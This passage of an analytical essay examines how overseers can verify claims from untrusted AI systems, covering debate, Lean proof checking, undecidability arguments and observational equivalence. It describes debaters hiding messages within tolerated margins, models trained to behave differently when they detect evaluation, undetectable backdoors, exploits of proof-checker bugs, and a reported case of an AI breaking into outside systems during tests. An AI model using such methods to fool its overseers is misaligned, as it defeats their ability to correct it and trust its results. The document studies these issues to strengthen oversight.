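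*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has B give a probability for each claim instead of finding the false one. A then chooses a claim and says whether B's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. B can rate every range at 99.9 per cent. A knows nothing about where the factor is, so it can't show that any of these figures is wrong. The judge sees 1,000 claims, each slightly doubtful, that must all be true for the number to be prime, and has no good reason to conclude that it is.

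The guarantee holds only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. This excludes A's bad argument, but it also excludes honest arguments that depend on a thousand steps all being right, as most long mathematical proofs do. The method seems better suited to claims with several overlapping lines of support.

### How well judges have done

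Experiments with real judges give a rough idea of how much evidence a debate supplies. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked people to judge questions about stories that they could not read. Either two people who had read the story debated the answer, or a single consultant argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues used a similar set-up with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges were people or a weaker model, and the debaters could support their case with quotations that the system confirmed were really in the story. If judges make mistakes equally often in both directions, the accuracies convert into evidence as follows:

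| Judge and help received | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people, single consultant | 74% | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Michael and colleagues: people, debate | 84% | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Khan and colleagues: people, no help | 60% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Khan and colleagues: people, debate | 88% | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| Khan and colleagues: weaker model, no help | 48% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Khan and colleagues: weaker model, debate | 76% | 3.2 | 1.7 |

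Debate clearly helped, but the best result gives less evidence than three rounds of the graph protocol. The judges lacked information more than ability, since most of them could have answered the questions after reading the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks. Judges were always more accurate with debate than with a consultant who argued for a randomly assigned answer. They were also more accurate with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judge could not see, but on other tasks this second comparison gave mixed results. All these models are at least two years old, and current ones may argue and judge quite differently.

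### Correct verdicts with something added

A debater can also pursue its own aims without affecting the verdict. Holland and colleagues study this in the protocol where A states a probability at each step. The judge overturns a probability only if it is wrong by more than a set margin, so A can shift each one within that margin to convey something about an unrelated question and still win.

The information A can pass on grows with the square of the nudge's size and in proportion to the number of rounds, so a long debate can reveal a lot even if each nudge is tiny. Holland and colleagues propose having B look for errors that go in the same direction over many rounds. This makes more work for the judge and limits this strategy without ruling out others.

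If a government uses a debate only to decide whether to accept a cipher, and the verdict is right, the way a debater selects and frames evidence does no harm. But officials who read the transcripts may also form opinions about the developer or rival ciphers, and the debater may have chosen the evidence to shape those opinions. The protocol does not protect officials from this.

### Proofs that a computer can check

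A formal proof needs neither debaters nor human judges, because a computer checks every step against the basic rules of logic. People used to write these proofs by hand. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took some 20 years of labour. This year, an Anthropic project produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

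In Lean, a fairly small program called the kernel checks each proof. The kernel should reject a bad step even if the AI system that wrote the proof is dishonest. A correct kernel never accepts a false theorem, so there is no soundness error for extra rounds to reduce. The entire false-acceptance rate comes from the trusted base, which is the parts of the procedure that the overseer relies on but the procedure doesn't check.

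| Part of the trusted base | Known problem | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the theorem | Some Lean files prove a different theorem from the paper they accompany | Experts read it, and a program compares it with the theorem proved |
| Definitions in the statement | Some run to thousands of lines that nobody is known to have checked | A shared library that many experts have examined |
| Axioms and logic | No known contradiction | A list of the axioms used, and a proof relative to set theory |
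| Kernel | In July it accepted a false disproof of a famous conjecture | Separately written kernels, some with proofs of correctness |
| Compiler, other software and hardware | A software bug made a bogus proof appear correct | Different programming languages and machines |

### Getting the statement right

An overseer can let the computer check the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof, but someone has to read the statement being proved, which is one line of Lean. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It was already defined in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the definition well over a year before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the wording to suit the proof.

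Other statements are harder to trust. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also examines the mathematics OpenAI released in October. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could wrongly assume, for about one result in eight, that Lean had checked the main theorem.

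Buzzard's most worrying example is the classification of finite simple groups. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and he has met nobody who claims to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He thinks the proof itself is the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

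A correct formal proof can also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that this happened with OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a task they rank as harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem computers can't solve. An overseer who cares only about the theorem can ignore the mismatch, but it matters to anyone who planned to reuse the steps in the written argument.

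### A false proof that passed two kernels

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. It passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, because the two programs had unrelated bugs (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's kernel failed to inspect one part of the proof, which contained an expression that a week-old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, and Lean's had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

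Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a logical error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and here the second checker had failed too. He would rather keep the kernel very small and build complicated features outside it, where a bug can't lead to a contradiction. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson's objection, though the mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from proofs that anyone had believed.

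The episode also shows why overseers can't judge a pair of checkers by how often each fails on ordinary proofs. An adversary will look for a proof that fools both. The overseer should instead estimate the probability that each checker has any exploitable bug, as Littlewood and Rushby did for a nuclear reactor's backup system.

The developers have tried to reduce this probability by proving a checker correct. Lean now comes with con-leche, a checker proved unable to accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that a bug in the compiler or other supporting software could still undermine this guarantee. The developers therefore also supply con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm.

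Two weaknesses remain. Lean's official kernel checked the proof of con-leche's correctness, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through. Claude also both found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and wrote con-leche, the latter under the supervision of the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. An overseer who distrusts Claude should give more weight to nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

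Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed a few lines of nonsense that Lean displayed with the blue ticks of a correct proof. A fault in how Lean cuts up strings of text caused this. It affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann hypothesis proof. But according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the kernels checked an exported copy of that proof that contains only data, so no malicious code in the original files could interfere.

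### What the checks of the Riemann hypothesis add up to

Mathematicians kept checking the proof after the community certified it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. The next day, six kernels accepted it on Rubinstein's machines.

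The six kernels amount to about three separate designs. Two are versions of Lean's own kernel, and lean4lean follows that kernel so closely that it shared the Collatz bug. Con-leche and con-ron use the same algorithm as each other, and nanoda is the third design.

For a rough estimate, suppose that Lean's design and nanoda each have a one in ten chance of containing a bug that someone could exploit, and con-leche's has a one in 1,000 chance because of its proof. Suppose also that only one false claim in 100 comes with an attempt to exploit such bugs, since most wrong proofs contain honest mistakes that any kernel would catch. If all this is independent, and every attempt succeeds when the bugs exist, the false-acceptance rate is

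0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million

or 23.3 bits of evidence. That is just enough for an overseer who started at 1 to 10,000 and wanted odds of 1,000 to 1. The inputs are guesses, and nobody could confirm such a low rate by testing. A mistake in the statement would set a separate floor, but a version that was easy to prove would probably have attracted an easy proof long before November.

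The short version of the proof adds less evidence than its length suggests, because it is a rewrite of the original rather than a fresh attempt. It does make a hidden exploit less likely, since the exploit would have had to survive the rewriting, and it should be easier for people to study.

### Accepting a proof without understanding it

Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but don't explain the proof. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with help from several AI systems. Its second draft is 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 simpler statements, none of which it proves outright.

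An overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true does not need the guide. But an accepted proof is evidence for only one exact statement. The overseer learns almost nothing from it about whether the method would work on a similar problem, or what would follow if the statement had left out a condition that people care about.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relies on what people can still check when they can't follow a whole answer. People may be unable to check a 50-page proof, but they can often check whether one step follows from the previous one. AI models set one another mathematical questions and criticise the answers. A critic has to identify a specific error or show that a crucial step is too obscure to check with reasonable effort. If a panel of AI judges disagrees about the criticism, people decide.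 The resulting ranking of eight models changed little when weaker models took over the human role.

A confirmed error shows that an answer is wrong, but critics' failure to find one doesn't show that it is right. Torres reports that on the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems with it. If nobody had found any, that would have been much weaker evidence than the kernels supplied, because nobody knows how often such readers miss a mistake. Marro and colleagues accept this limit and define correctness relative to a particular set of critics and a fixed amount of checking.

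Some institutions now test understanding separately. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, think AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) limits each author to five submissions and requires a video of an author explaining the work. The video gives reviewers some evidence about whether anyone could answer questions about a theorem, though it can't show that the theorem is true.

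### Which claims fit these forms

Strong proofs from an untrusted system are available for several kinds of claim:

- If a claim says that something exists, such as a factor or a counterexample, the prover can simply produce it.
- If it concerns the result of a fixed calculation, a second system can repeat the work and point to any wrong step.
- For a theorem, or a claim that a program meets an exact specification, the prover can write a formal proof.
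- An interactive proof can cover an astronomical number of cases, provided the prover can do the work.

A working attack proves that a cipher is weak, but proving that a cipher is sound requires ruling out every possible attack. If we limit the length of the attacking program and the memory it can use, whether the cipher is sound becomes a question in PSPACE, so Shamir's theorem guarantees that an interactive proof exists. But as far as anyone knows, the honest prover would have to do about as much work as trying every attack.

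A developer could more realistically offer a formal proof that any efficient attack on the cipher would also solve a lattice problem believed to be hard. The government could check that proof thoroughly, but it would still need other evidence that the lattice problem is hard and that the equipment it buys matches the mathematical description of the cipher.

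## Claims that cannot be verified in principle

The government in the running example has no realistic way to get a proof that its new cipher is unbreakable. People often call such claims unverifiable, but they use that word for three different situations:

- A kind of question is undecidable if no single procedure answers every case correctly. A particular case may still be easy.
- Two hypotheses have the property of observational equivalence if they give every observation open to the overseer the same probability. More observations of the same sort can't help, but a new sort might.
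- Evidence can exist but cost too much to find or interpret, as with a cipher's hidden weaknesses. A better method, or a more capable system that supplies the answer, may bring it within reach.

Even when a kind of question is undecidable, some instances of it can be answered. For example, if a program prints "hello" and has no loops, another program can easily establish in advance that it will stop. Writers on AI often overlook this and conclude from a proof of undecidability that nobody can answer the question in the case they care about. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), for instance, describes computers as "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them".

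### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always determine whether other programs will eventually stop. Suppose a program D could. Someone could write a program G that takes any program's code, uses D to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code, and does the opposite. When G is given its own code, it runs forever if D predicts that it will stop, and stops if D predicts that it will run forever, so D is wrong in both cases.

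In 1953, Henry Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. The property in question must depend on a program's behaviour and not on how someone wrote the code, and some programs must have it while others lack it. "Gives a safe answer to every input" is an example. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, includes the standard proof:

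1. Choose a program S that has the property. A program that runs for ever without answering lacks it.
2. To find out whether some program M stops on an input w, write a new program that first runs M on w. If M stops, the new program then behaves exactly like S.
3. The new program has the property if M stops, and lacks it if M runs for ever.
4. A checker that was right about every program would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

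If a silent program has the property, as with "never opens the safe", the same argument works with the roles exchanged.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that reaches the right verdict on every program, but it doesn't show that any particular program is beyond checking. For example, an overseer can be sure that a program will never open a safe if it contains no instruction for doing so.

Some individual programs are much harder to verify. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote. If someone proves the conjecture, an overseer can approve the program at once.

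Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem is a more lasting obstacle. A program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of set theory will run forever if the axioms are consistent, but in that case nobody can prove from those axioms alone that it will. Mathematicians are still confident that it will run forever, because they have used the axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction.

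### Chaitin's theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses usually has a complexity of about a million bits. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that every sound formal system, meaning one that proves only true statements, has a limit such that the system cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it.

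Suppose a 10,000-bit program searches the system's proofs for one showing that some string has a complexity above a given number, and prints the first such string it finds. Setting the number to 11,000 adds about 14 bits. If the search succeeded, a program of about 10,014 bits would print a string that the system had proved needs more than 11,000 bits, so the system would have proved something false. If the system is sound, the search therefore never succeeds.

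Nearly all long strings have a complexity above this limit. There are fewer than 2^11,001 programs of up to 11,000 bits, so they can print fewer than one in 2^988,999 of all million-bit strings. An overseer who tosses a fair coin a million times can therefore be almost certain that the result has a complexity above 11,000, although the system can never prove it. The main doubt would be whether the string had secretly come from a pseudorandom generator, in which case its complexity could be very low.

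In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) applies Chaitin's argument to AI. Hasan writes an AI system's input, output and a safety policy as one string, and proves that no sound formal system can show both that the string complies with the policy and that its complexity exceeds a certain limit. Hasan then concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above any fixed level of complexity.

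The theorem is Chaitin's with an extra condition, and the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Chaitin's argument rules out a proof that the string is complex, but an overseer needs only a proof that it complies. For example, if the policy requires the string to begin with a 1, half of all strings comply. That is enough to satisfy Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and a verifier can certify each one by reading a single bit. If the conclusion were right, Hasan's recommendation that AI systems attach a proof to each output wouldn't help with complex cases, because those proofs wouldn't exist.

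### Checkers that never look inside

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no checker of AI systems can at once be sound (never approving a misaligned system), complete (approving every aligned one) and fast. Agarwal acknowledges that the ingredients are well established and presents their combination as new.

The argument first applies Rice's theorem to systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal accepts that this doesn't strictly cover today's language models, which have finite precision and a limited context. For ordinary neural networks, the argument relies on a 2017 proof that checking even simple properties is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no fast method works for every network, though a particular network may still be easy to check.

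The second part is that a fast checker can try only a limited number of inputs, and some misaligned system will behave exactly like an aligned one on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that outputs 1 when its input is above a threshold, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between those numbers, so a checker that tries no input in that range can't distinguish them. But a checker that reads the threshold from the code needs only one comparison. The proof applies only to checkers that test a system on inputs without reading its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

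Agarwal's own experiment uses a checker that does read the weights. The checker calculates limits on what a small network can output for a whole region of inputs at once. It guaranteed the right output across 49 per cent of the region that mattered, which contains infinitely many points. It failed on larger areas, either because the limits were too loose or because the network, which was 95 per cent accurate, made mistakes there.

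### Systems that modify themselves

Real computers have finite memory, so an overseer could in principle check everything a particular computer might do. Gumbau Mezquita replies with a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which shows that no procedure can even list all the statements that are true of every finite structure. The theorem matters if one guarantee has to cover every possible finite machine. As Gumbau Mezquita accepts, it doesn't prevent an overseer from checking one fixed machine, although the check may take far too long.

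The more original part of the paper is about systems that rewrite their own code. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, if a rule for self-modification makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can always tell whether the next change will alter a program's safety status. Gumbau Mezquita describes this new application of Rice's theorem as the theorem "one level up", which seems right.

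Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that people can certify a system's lasting safety only if the system eventually stops changing what it does. This doesn't follow, because a proof that no algorithm works for every system doesn't show that nobody can certify a particular one. For example, call a program safe if it always answers with an even number. Suppose each modification adds 1 to all of a program's answers if its answer to the input 0 is 0, and adds 2 to all of them otherwise. A program that always answers 0 then becomes unsafe, so the theorem applies to this rule. But a program that always answers 2 will go on to answer 4, then 6, then 8. Anyone can prove that every version of it is safe, even though it never stops changing.

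The paper also argues that AI systems can't solve the problem by supervising one another. A supervisor that sees only part of another system's behaviour can miss a violation, and one powerful enough to see everything would need a supervisor of its own. This argument leaves out weak supervisors that check proofs instead of watching behaviour. Lean's kernel is far less capable than the AI systems that write proofs for it, but it can confirm a theorem about infinitely many numbers.

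### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who reads a program's code and decides whether it may run. Every decision needs evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. What such evidence can confirm depends on the rule:

| Rule | Can evidence expose every program that breaks it? | Can evidence clear every program that keeps it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
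| Publish the same report whichever secret it receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A record of a program's run will show if it has opened the safe, but no record of what it has done so far can show that it never will. For the secrecy rule, two reports that match so far may differ later, and a report that seems to have ended early may only be slow. For the last rule, an unanswered request may still be answered, and a program that has answered every request so far may ignore the next one.

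Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can clear every compliant program only if a finite record of visible behaviour is always enough to establish compliance, and therefore suggests rules such as "publish a signed statement before acting". Such rules are easier to verify, but the gatekeeper may care more about the safe than about the signed statement.

The paper also shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound checker will never approve. The program searches for proof that the checker approves it, and opens the safe if it finds any. A sound checker can't approve it, because the program would then find the proof and open the safe. So the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut. The program needs to be only slightly longer than the checker. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the program was fewer than 950 characters longer than the checker.

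A time limit on programs makes every rule decidable, because a checker can run each program until the limit. But someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that is always right must therefore use nearly all the time allowed.

These traps are rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, and about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running them for 128 steps exposed every known unsafe one. By the formula for track records, passing that test could provide up to 15 bits of evidence that another program generated the same way is safe. It would provide almost no evidence about a program whose author knew the test, since the author could make the program wait until step 129 before doing anything unsafe.

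Pérez-Acle credits Turing, Rice and others with the main ideas, but the paper adds results on which rules evidence can confirm and on the size of the programs a checker misses. Of the four 2026 papers, this one adds the most and has the most careful discussion of what its theorems mean for real systems.

### A verdict the system cannot give

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use a similar program to compare people with AI systems. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may say "don't know", and trusted if people assume it is accurate.

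Suppose such a system checks whether programs always stop. Someone writes a program that runs the system on the program's own code, loops forever if the verdict is "always stops", and stops otherwise. An accurate system can't return "always stops" for this program, because that verdict would make the program loop forever. The program therefore stops, and people who trust the system can prove this in a few lines.

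Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an accurate, trusted system can't reason at a human level, which they define as being able to solve every case a person can provably solve. But the human proof assumes that the system is accurate, and if it isn't, the program in the proof may loop forever. A second AI system that made the same assumption could write the same proof, so the ability isn't unique to humans.

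They describe their proof as a restatement of Gödel's. Their formal treatment of trust is new, and they extend the result to systems that give probabilities. They acknowledge that a system could solve a vast number of interesting cases. An overseer loses little if an accurate system outputs "don't know" for a program designed to defeat it.

### Building systems that people can prove safe

An overseer can often avoid these limits by accepting only systems that come with a proof. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that nobody can check alignment for arbitrary AI models, but argues that developers can build aligned systems from a finite set of operations they have already proved to be aligned. It also calls for every system to be guaranteed to stop.

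Software engineers already use this approach. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, which lets people add small programs to the core of an operating system. A verifier accepts only the programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it is safe. In both cases, the checker must reject every unsafe program but only has to accept a required set of safe ones.

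Gumbau Mezquita objects that Melo and colleagues' restriction doesn't give a guarantee covering all finite machines. But a government buying encryption equipment needs a guarantee only for that equipment. It can require suppliers to prove that their software follows the cipher's specification, and reject any who can't. Suppliers lose some freedom in how they write the software, and the government may have to turn down some good products.

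This approach is much harder to apply to large language models. Developers train them instead of assembling them from proven parts, and "aligned" has no exact definition that everyone accepts. A developer could more easily prove that a small program around the model blocks certain actions.

### When the likelihood ratio is exactly 1

Undecidability limits what an overseer can work out from a program's code. Observational equivalence prevents an overseer from verifying a claim even with unlimited computing power, because every observation is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. Each observation therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and no number of observations changes the odds.

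Usually only some of the alternatives to a claim are equivalent to it. Testing can then rule out the others, but the odds that the claim is true can never rise above

prior probability of the claim ÷ prior probability of the equivalent alternatives

The earlier example of an undetectable backdoor had the same kind of limit. Clean inspections could raise the odds that the model was sound to at most 96 to 1.

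In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan uses observational equivalence to argue against AI alignment. He compares a system that always tells people the truth with one that tells the truth until it gains power over humanity on 1 January 2026, and then lies. Both would have behaved identically before that date, so he concludes that no research before then could have shown which one people had built.

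Arvan is right that past behaviour alone couldn't separate the two hypotheses, but equal likelihoods don't make them equally probable. The same argument applies to a bridge that will stand until a particular midnight and then fall. Engineers ignore that possibility because nothing they know about bridges would cause it. The worry is more reasonable for an AI system, since training might produce one that behaves well only while people can correct it. How seriously to take this depends on evidence about training, which can change the prior.

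Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, calls perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible", because nobody can list every case that a safety rule covers. But a system could learn a rule correctly from a limited number of examples, as people do with addition, though it would be difficult to know that it had.

### Systems that recognise tests

A system might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere if it can detect when it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that an overseer's tests can't distinguish between two kinds of system that behave identically in all of those tests but differently outside them. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the more useful question is how easily such systems could exist.

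Santos-Grueiro simulates software agents that must cross a grid without touching lava. In the tests, guardrails always mark the safe route. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes risky short cuts when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the other 0.008 per cent. When guardrails were present only half the time, the careful agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the other 48.4 per cent. A tester who had thought of removing some guardrails would have noticed the difference almost immediately.

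Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to reply "refuse" when its instructions said it was under evaluation and "comply" when they said it was in ordinary use. On new questions, the model gave the right reply every time if the instructions kept their original wording. When the instructions were reworded, it was right only 15.9 per cent of the time and usually gave neither reply. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a model that changes its behaviour during tests, but not how often this happens by accident. In this case, rewording the test would have revealed that something was wrong.

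The harder it is for a system to recognise tests, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use. Suppose the two are equally common, and what the system sees gives it I bits of information about which one it is in. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any kind of action can differ between them by at most √(2I). If I = 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference of less than one in a million would require I to be below about 5 × 10^-13. The bound can therefore help with common misbehaviour, but it gives little reassurance about rare disasters.

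Santos-Grueiro notes several limits on what follows from the theorem. Testing is still indispensable for measuring what systems can do and rejecting incompetent ones. Good behaviour in a test doesn't imply that a system is deceiving anyone. Benchmarks give valid estimates of performance under the conditions they cover, but it is a mistake to treat those estimates as facts about how the system behaves everywhere.

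### Looking inside the system

Santos-Grueiro points out that two systems may give the same answers in a test while their internal activity differs. If an overseer with access to their internals can measure that difference, the likelihood ratio for the two systems is no longer 1.

Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of models that behave well only in tests and 5 per cent of sound models. A flag is then 16 times as likely for a model that behaves well only in tests as for a sound one, and the absence of a flag is nearly 5 times as likely (0.95 ÷ 0.20) for a sound model. To estimate these rates, researchers need examples of both kinds of model, but a model deliberately trained to misbehave may differ internally from one that learned to do so by itself. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current methods for studying models' internals are good enough for robust guarantees.

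An overseer who has a complete copy of a model and its software can in principle work out what the model would do with any input. If two models would behave differently on some input, their copies must also differ, so the models are not observationally equivalent to this overseer. However, working out the behavior may take more computation than the overseer can do. Under the cryptographic assumptions discussed earlier, some backdoors would be undetectable to any efficient examiner, even one who could read the whole model.

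### Sorting particular claims

The same word, "unverifiable", can therefore cover a claim that someone may prove tomorrow and one that no observation could ever affect. Eight kinds of claim show the range:

| Claim | Main obstacle | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | No procedure finds a proof or disproof of every statement | A proof that a computer has checked |
| A program will stop | No procedure works for every program | Running it until it stops, or a proof |
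| An AI system has no hidden aim | Tests can't separate it from a system that behaves well only in tests | Knowledge of its training and internals |
| An unrecorded event took place | The traces may have gone | Indirect traces and background knowledge |
| A forecast for the next century | The outcome lies in the future | Known causes and records of similar forecasts |
| A counterfactual | Nobody can observe what didn't happen | Experiments on similar cases, or an exact rerun |
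| An AI system has private experience | Nobody has an agreed way to infer experience from physical facts | A theory of consciousness, if it is right |
| A judgement of value | People may agree on every fact and still disagree | Facts about consequences, and checks for consistency |

At noon on the day Julius Caesar died, the number of birds above Rome was either odd or even, and somebody there could have tried to count them. As far as anyone knows, no surviving trace favours either answer, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. Other unrecorded events are easier to establish. A fire, for example, may leave ash even if nobody wrote about it.

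A published attack could disprove tomorrow a forecast that nobody will break a cipher in the next 100 years, but nobody can confirm the forecast until the 100 years are over. Until then, overseers can look at how long similar ciphers have lasted and how accurate the forecaster has been over shorter periods. Very few people have made enough 100-year forecasts for anyone to measure their accuracy.

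Counterfactuals about individual cases can remain uncertain even after unlimited experiments. Suppose a huge trial finds that 50 per cent of patients recover with a drug and 30 per cent without it. This doesn't establish whether a particular treated patient who recovered would have stayed ill without the drug. The drug might help 20 per cent of people and harm nobody, in which case 40 per cent of the treated patients who recovered would have stayed ill without it. Or 50 per cent of people might recover only with the drug and 30 per cent only without it, in which case all of the treated patients who recovered would have stayed ill without it. Both possibilities predict the same trial results, so enrolling more patients can't show which is true.

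Counterfactual claims about AI systems can be much easier to verify. If researchers have saved a model, its input and the random numbers it used, they can change one sentence of the input and run the model again. This shows what the model would have written, though not how people would have responded.

Whether an AI system has experiences is hard to determine, even with complete access to its internals. A language model trained on human writing may describe feelings whether or not it has any, so its descriptions are weak evidence. A theory that links experience to certain internal processes could make measurements of those processes informative. But researchers mainly test such theories on people, who can report what they experience, and applying the results to a very different system requires assuming that the same link holds there. If two hypotheses agree about everything the system does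 and every physical process inside it, and disagree only about whether it has experiences, no measurement of the system can favour either one.

Evidence can also change people's minds about values. Someone who thinks a cheap cipher is worth a small risk to state secrets may reconsider after learning how much damage a leak would do. But two officials could agree about the probability and consequences of a leak and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. Philosophers dispute whether there is any remaining fact that one of them has wrong. An AI system could prove that a cipher meets the government's standard, but the proof wouldn't show that the standard was the right one.

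## Deciding when the available evidence falls short

An overseer often has to act on a claim before anyone can settle it. Suppose an AI system has designed its own successor and claims that the successor is safe to deploy, and the company's safety board must decide whether to accept the claim. The figures in this example are illustrative.

The board thinks deploying an unsafe successor would do a million times as much harm as deploying a safe one would do good, so it requires odds of a million to one that the successor is safe. The system's assertion that it is safe is almost no evidence, because the system might well say the same about an unsafe successor. The board starts from the design record, in which all eight earlier redesigns turned out to be safe. The formula for track records then gives prior odds of 9 to 1 that the ninth is safe. The successor passes every test, but there is a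 1 in 1,000 chance that some fault would let an unsafe one pass them all.

| Quantity | Value | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 9 to 1 | 3.2 |
| Most the tests can add | 1,000 to 1 | 10.0 |
| Best possible final odds | 9,000 to 1 | 13.1 |
| Required odds | 1,000,000 to 1 | 19.9 |
| Shortfall | A factor of 111 | 6.8 |

At odds of 9,000 to 1, the successor is about 99.99 per cent likely to be safe, but the expected loss from the remaining risk is 111 times the gain. Accepting the successor is therefore not worth the risk, and more tests of the same kind would not change that.

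### Ways to close the gap

The board could add a second check of a different kind. To close the gap, this check would have to catch at least 99.1 per cent of the unsafe successors that got past the first. A check that accepts one in 1,000 unsafe successors would easily do this if its errors were independent of the first check's. But if the two checks' errors had a correlation of 0.39, the figure for Kohli's AI judges, the second would also fail in about 39 per cent of the cases where the first did. The odds would then rise to only 23,000 to 1.

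Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. By the formula for track records, finding four known cases out of four suggests an 83 per cent chance of finding another. That figure may be too high, because earlier searches had already found those four. Claude also reviewed the transcripts that the first stage of the scan had flagged, so a blind spot in Claude could have affected the result.

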